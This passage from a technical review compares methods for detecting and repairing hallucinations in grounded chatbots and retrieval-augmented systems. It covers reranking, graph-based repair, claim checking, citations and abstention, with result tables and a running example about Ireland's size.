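AS(s⁽ⁱ⁾) = Σⱼ Entailment(s⁽ⁱ⁾, s⁽ʲ⁾)

Wan and colleagues trained models on *FaithDial* and sampled five candidates for each reply. With the smallest GPT-2 and nucleus sampling, these shares of replies were faithful:

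| Test conversations | No ranking | Highest probability | Most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 91.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| CMU-DoG | 38.3% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Topical-Chat | 14.6% | 16.7% | 15.1% |

Ranking usually helped the other models too, but for T5 on Topical-Chat, choosing the most probable reply lowered the share of faithful replies from 26.4% to 23.8%. A classifier that was also trained on *FaithDial* made all these judgements. Dziri and colleagues' own classifier had missed most of the hallucinations that people found there, so the true rates of faithful replies are probably lower.

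Neither score compares the finished reply with the snippet, unlike the resampling tests that Rashkin and colleagues used. Ranking therefore strengthens whatever answer the generator already favours. Suppose the replies about Ireland differ only in the rank, nothing else affects the scores, and the entailment classifier makes no mistakes. With five candidates, the chance of ending up with the right rank is:

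| Chance that a single reply has the right rank | Highest probability | Most agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 16% |

Ranking the replies will remove most of the wrong ones if the generator usually gets Ireland's rank right, but it will discard most of the correct ones if the generator usually writes "largest". Agreement among samples from one model isn't independent evidence, as Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works.

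### Repairing a reply from a graph of facts

Neural Path Hunter, which Dziri and colleagues proposed alongside their study of GPT-2's errors, edits a finished reply using a graph of facts. A classifier marks the entities that look wrong, and the system blanks them out. A language model then reads the conversation and the remaining words and produces a vector for each gap. The system compares each vector with the entities in the nearby part of the graph and inserts the best match. In the conversation about Roald Dahl, it replaced *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

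The classifier found 61% of the wrong text that people had marked in 500 replies, and 83% of what it flagged was wrong. Dziri and colleagues then took 200 flagged replies from each of three chatbots and had people judge them before and after repair:

| Chatbot | Hallucinated before | Hallucinated after | Fluent before | Fluent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-KG | 97.5% | 56.5% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
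| AdapterBot | 95.5% | 59.0% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT2-KE | 97.0% | 58.5% | 91.5% | 86.0% |

The repairs fixed roughly two in five of the faulty replies. The sample includes only flagged replies, so the trial doesn't count errors the classifier missed.

Neural Path Hunter would probably leave "Ireland is the largest of the British Isles" unchanged, because both entities are right and a typical graph would record only that Ireland belongs to the British Isles. If the classifier flagged "Ireland", the system might replace it with "Great Britain", which would make the sentence true but no longer about the island the user asked about. The system could correct the rank only if the graph stored it as a fact, such as "Ireland, rank by area in the British Isles, second", and the classifier treated "largest" as replaceable. Storing the areas of all the islands wouldn't be enough, because the system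 looks up entities and doesn't compare numbers.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, use a graph both while the reply is being written and afterwards. When the conversation mentions an entity or relation from the graph, RHO adds two vectors to the usual vector w for each of its tokens:

w̃ = w + w_local + w_global

The local vector represents that entity or relation alone. The global vector mixes all the facts in the relevant part of the graph, giving more weight to those that best match the token. After the generator produces several replies, a second model estimates how well each one can be traced to the supplied facts, and RHO keeps the best.

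| System | Faithful | Altered facts only | Unsupported additions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter | 72.67% | 8.67% | 18.00% |
| BART with Neural Path Hunter | 75.00% | 9.33% | 15.33% |
| RHO without the final ranking | 80.67% | 7.67% | 10.67% |
| RHO | 81.67% | 7.67% | 10.00% |

RHO's advantage comes mostly from making fewer unsupported additions. It made only slightly fewer altered-fact errors than the other systems, and its final ranking did not affect how many it made. The ranking probably couldn't correct the Ireland error either, because the true and false replies contain the same entities and lead back to the same facts, and the graph would again have to include the rank.

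### Checking a draft and revising it

Systems that work with ordinary text can check each claim in a draft against passages. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI agents that search, describes the usual steps: write a draft, pick out the claims that can be checked, search for evidence on each, then revise the draft and add citations. This roughly doubles the time to produce an answer, and it can't correct a claim if the search doesn't find relevant evidence. *PAVE* (2026) makes a similar check against passages the system has already retrieved. It scores how well they support each claim and revises the answer if the support is too weak.

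Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways to revise. A detector first flagged 916 answers and summaries. A language model then checked each of their 7,926 claims against the source, and the system deleted unsupported claims, replaced them with source text, or rewrote them. If it couldn't find an acceptable replacement, it deleted the claim. Three language-model judges then looked for unsupported content in the results. (One of them was the same Qwen model that had checked the claims.)

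| Treatment | Claims kept | Still faulty: Llama judge | Still faulty: Qwen judge | Still faulty: Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% | 54.4% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% | 61.9% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% | 65.2% | 97.7% |

The three judges ranked the methods in the same order but disagreed on the size of the improvement. All three also marked more of the 916 uncorrected answers as faulty than human annotators did (80.8%). The table is therefore better evidence of which method removes the most unsupported content than of how much remains.

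The main drawback was the loss of correct material. The checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims that people had marked, but about 60% of the claims it flagged were supported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that had no faults. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether the revised answers were still useful or fluent.

Deleting the false Ireland claim would leave the user without an answer. Replacing it should work well, because the system looks for the source passage that shares the most words with the claim, and would find "Ireland is the second-largest island of the British Isles". Word overlap is good for finding this correction, even though it is a poor test for the error. Rewriting the claim could also restore "second" and suit the conversation better. All three remedies depend on the checker detecting the wrong rank. An extra test for new names, numbers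 and dates in the revised text wouldn't help, since "largest" is already in the source.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) suggests that models readily correct an error once they see evidence against it. One Qwen model made 33 unsupported final claims in 512 trials, while a Gemma model made none. Qwen corrected all 33 when given contrary evidence, but changed none when the check returned no information. In a separate test of 64 cases, automatic checking reduced errors by 10 and didn't make any correct answers wrong. Showing the model the sentence about Ireland should therefore work better than running a check that returns nothing relevant.

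The source of the evidence matters for the same reason. Huang describes Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about its own draft, answers them and revises. The model should catch the error if it answers "Is Ireland the largest of the British Isles?" from the snippet, but it may repeat the error if it answers from memory, especially for a less famous island. RARR searches for outside evidence before it revises, but Huang warns that a well-supported edit can still change the answer's intended meaning.

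Revising the first reply and checking its claims also reduced detected hallucinations in the Indian consumer chatbot that Anaokar and colleagues studied. That chatbot's replies are closer to ordinary chat than the 916 answers are.

### Citations and exact quotations

An assistant can also help users check a reply themselves. A citation after each sentence narrows the search to one page or passage, and a good one points to the exact lines. Huang lists two tests for citations: whether the cited text covers the whole statement, and whether each citation adds some support.

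The false Ireland reply would fail the first test, but the citation wouldn't correct it and could make it more convincing, because the citation would lead to a real page about the right island. Users would have no warning unless they opened the page and saw "second-largest". *SoK* also describes agents that attach irrelevant evidence to a claim because the format requires a source. In the commercial systems that Do Rosario and colleagues tested, nearly all the wrong answers came with sources.

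Labels showing where each passage came from may not make answers more accurate either. According to Huang, adding them to one system raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

Exact quotation is stricter, because a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the source. If the assistant must quote a full sentence, "Ireland is the largest island of the British Isles" will fail. But a short quotation can pass and still mislead. A reply that calls Ireland the "largest island of the British Isles" would pass a simple text search, because those words appear in the snippet immediately after "second-". The check should require the whole phrase, including the rank and comparison set.

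A correct quotation can also be irrelevant. In one of Mulakkayala and colleagues' examples, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu. A quotation can also be incomplete. If the source reads "It is the second-largest island" and names the region in an earlier sentence, quoting only the later sentence leaves out the region. The assistant would need to quote the earlier sentence too, or add the region in its own words.

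### Declining to answer

When the evidence is missing or too uncertain, an assistant can decline to answer. Huang describes a method called conformal abstention, which samples several responses and measures how similar they are. Developers use calibration examples to set the level of agreement needed for an answer, so that the error rate stays within a chosen limit. The error rate may exceed that limit if real questions differ from the examples.

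If half the sampled replies describe Ireland as the largest and half as the second-largest, this method will probably give no answer. That prevents the error but withholds an answer that was in the snippet. If all the replies describe it as the largest, the method will accept the false reply. Simhi and colleagues found errors of this kind, in which models gave wrong answers with high certainty to questions they could answer correctly with a different prompt.

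Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, which Huang also reviews, builds the choice into each word. It runs the model with prompts that favour its memory, the supplied text and declining to answer, and combines their scores:

z = w_p z_p + w_c z_c + (1 − w_p − w_c) z_a

Here z_p, z_c and z_a are the scores from the three prompts, in that order. The weights w_p and w_c depend on how confident the model is in its memory and in the supplied text. When both are low, the scores for declining count most. This should help when the search finds nothing about Ireland's size, but a confident memory that Ireland is the largest would still push the reply towards the error.

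Some methods designed for other purposes also make models decline to answer more often. For example, Lee and colleagues' FCD raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0% when passages lacked the answer and the instructions asked for "unknown" in such cases.

A system can also withhold part of an answer. Conformal factuality, another method in Huang's review, scores the claims in a draft and makes the answer less specific until the remaining claims meet a chosen standard. For the false Ireland reply, it might leave only "Ireland is one of the British Isles", which is true but leaves out how Ireland compares in size.
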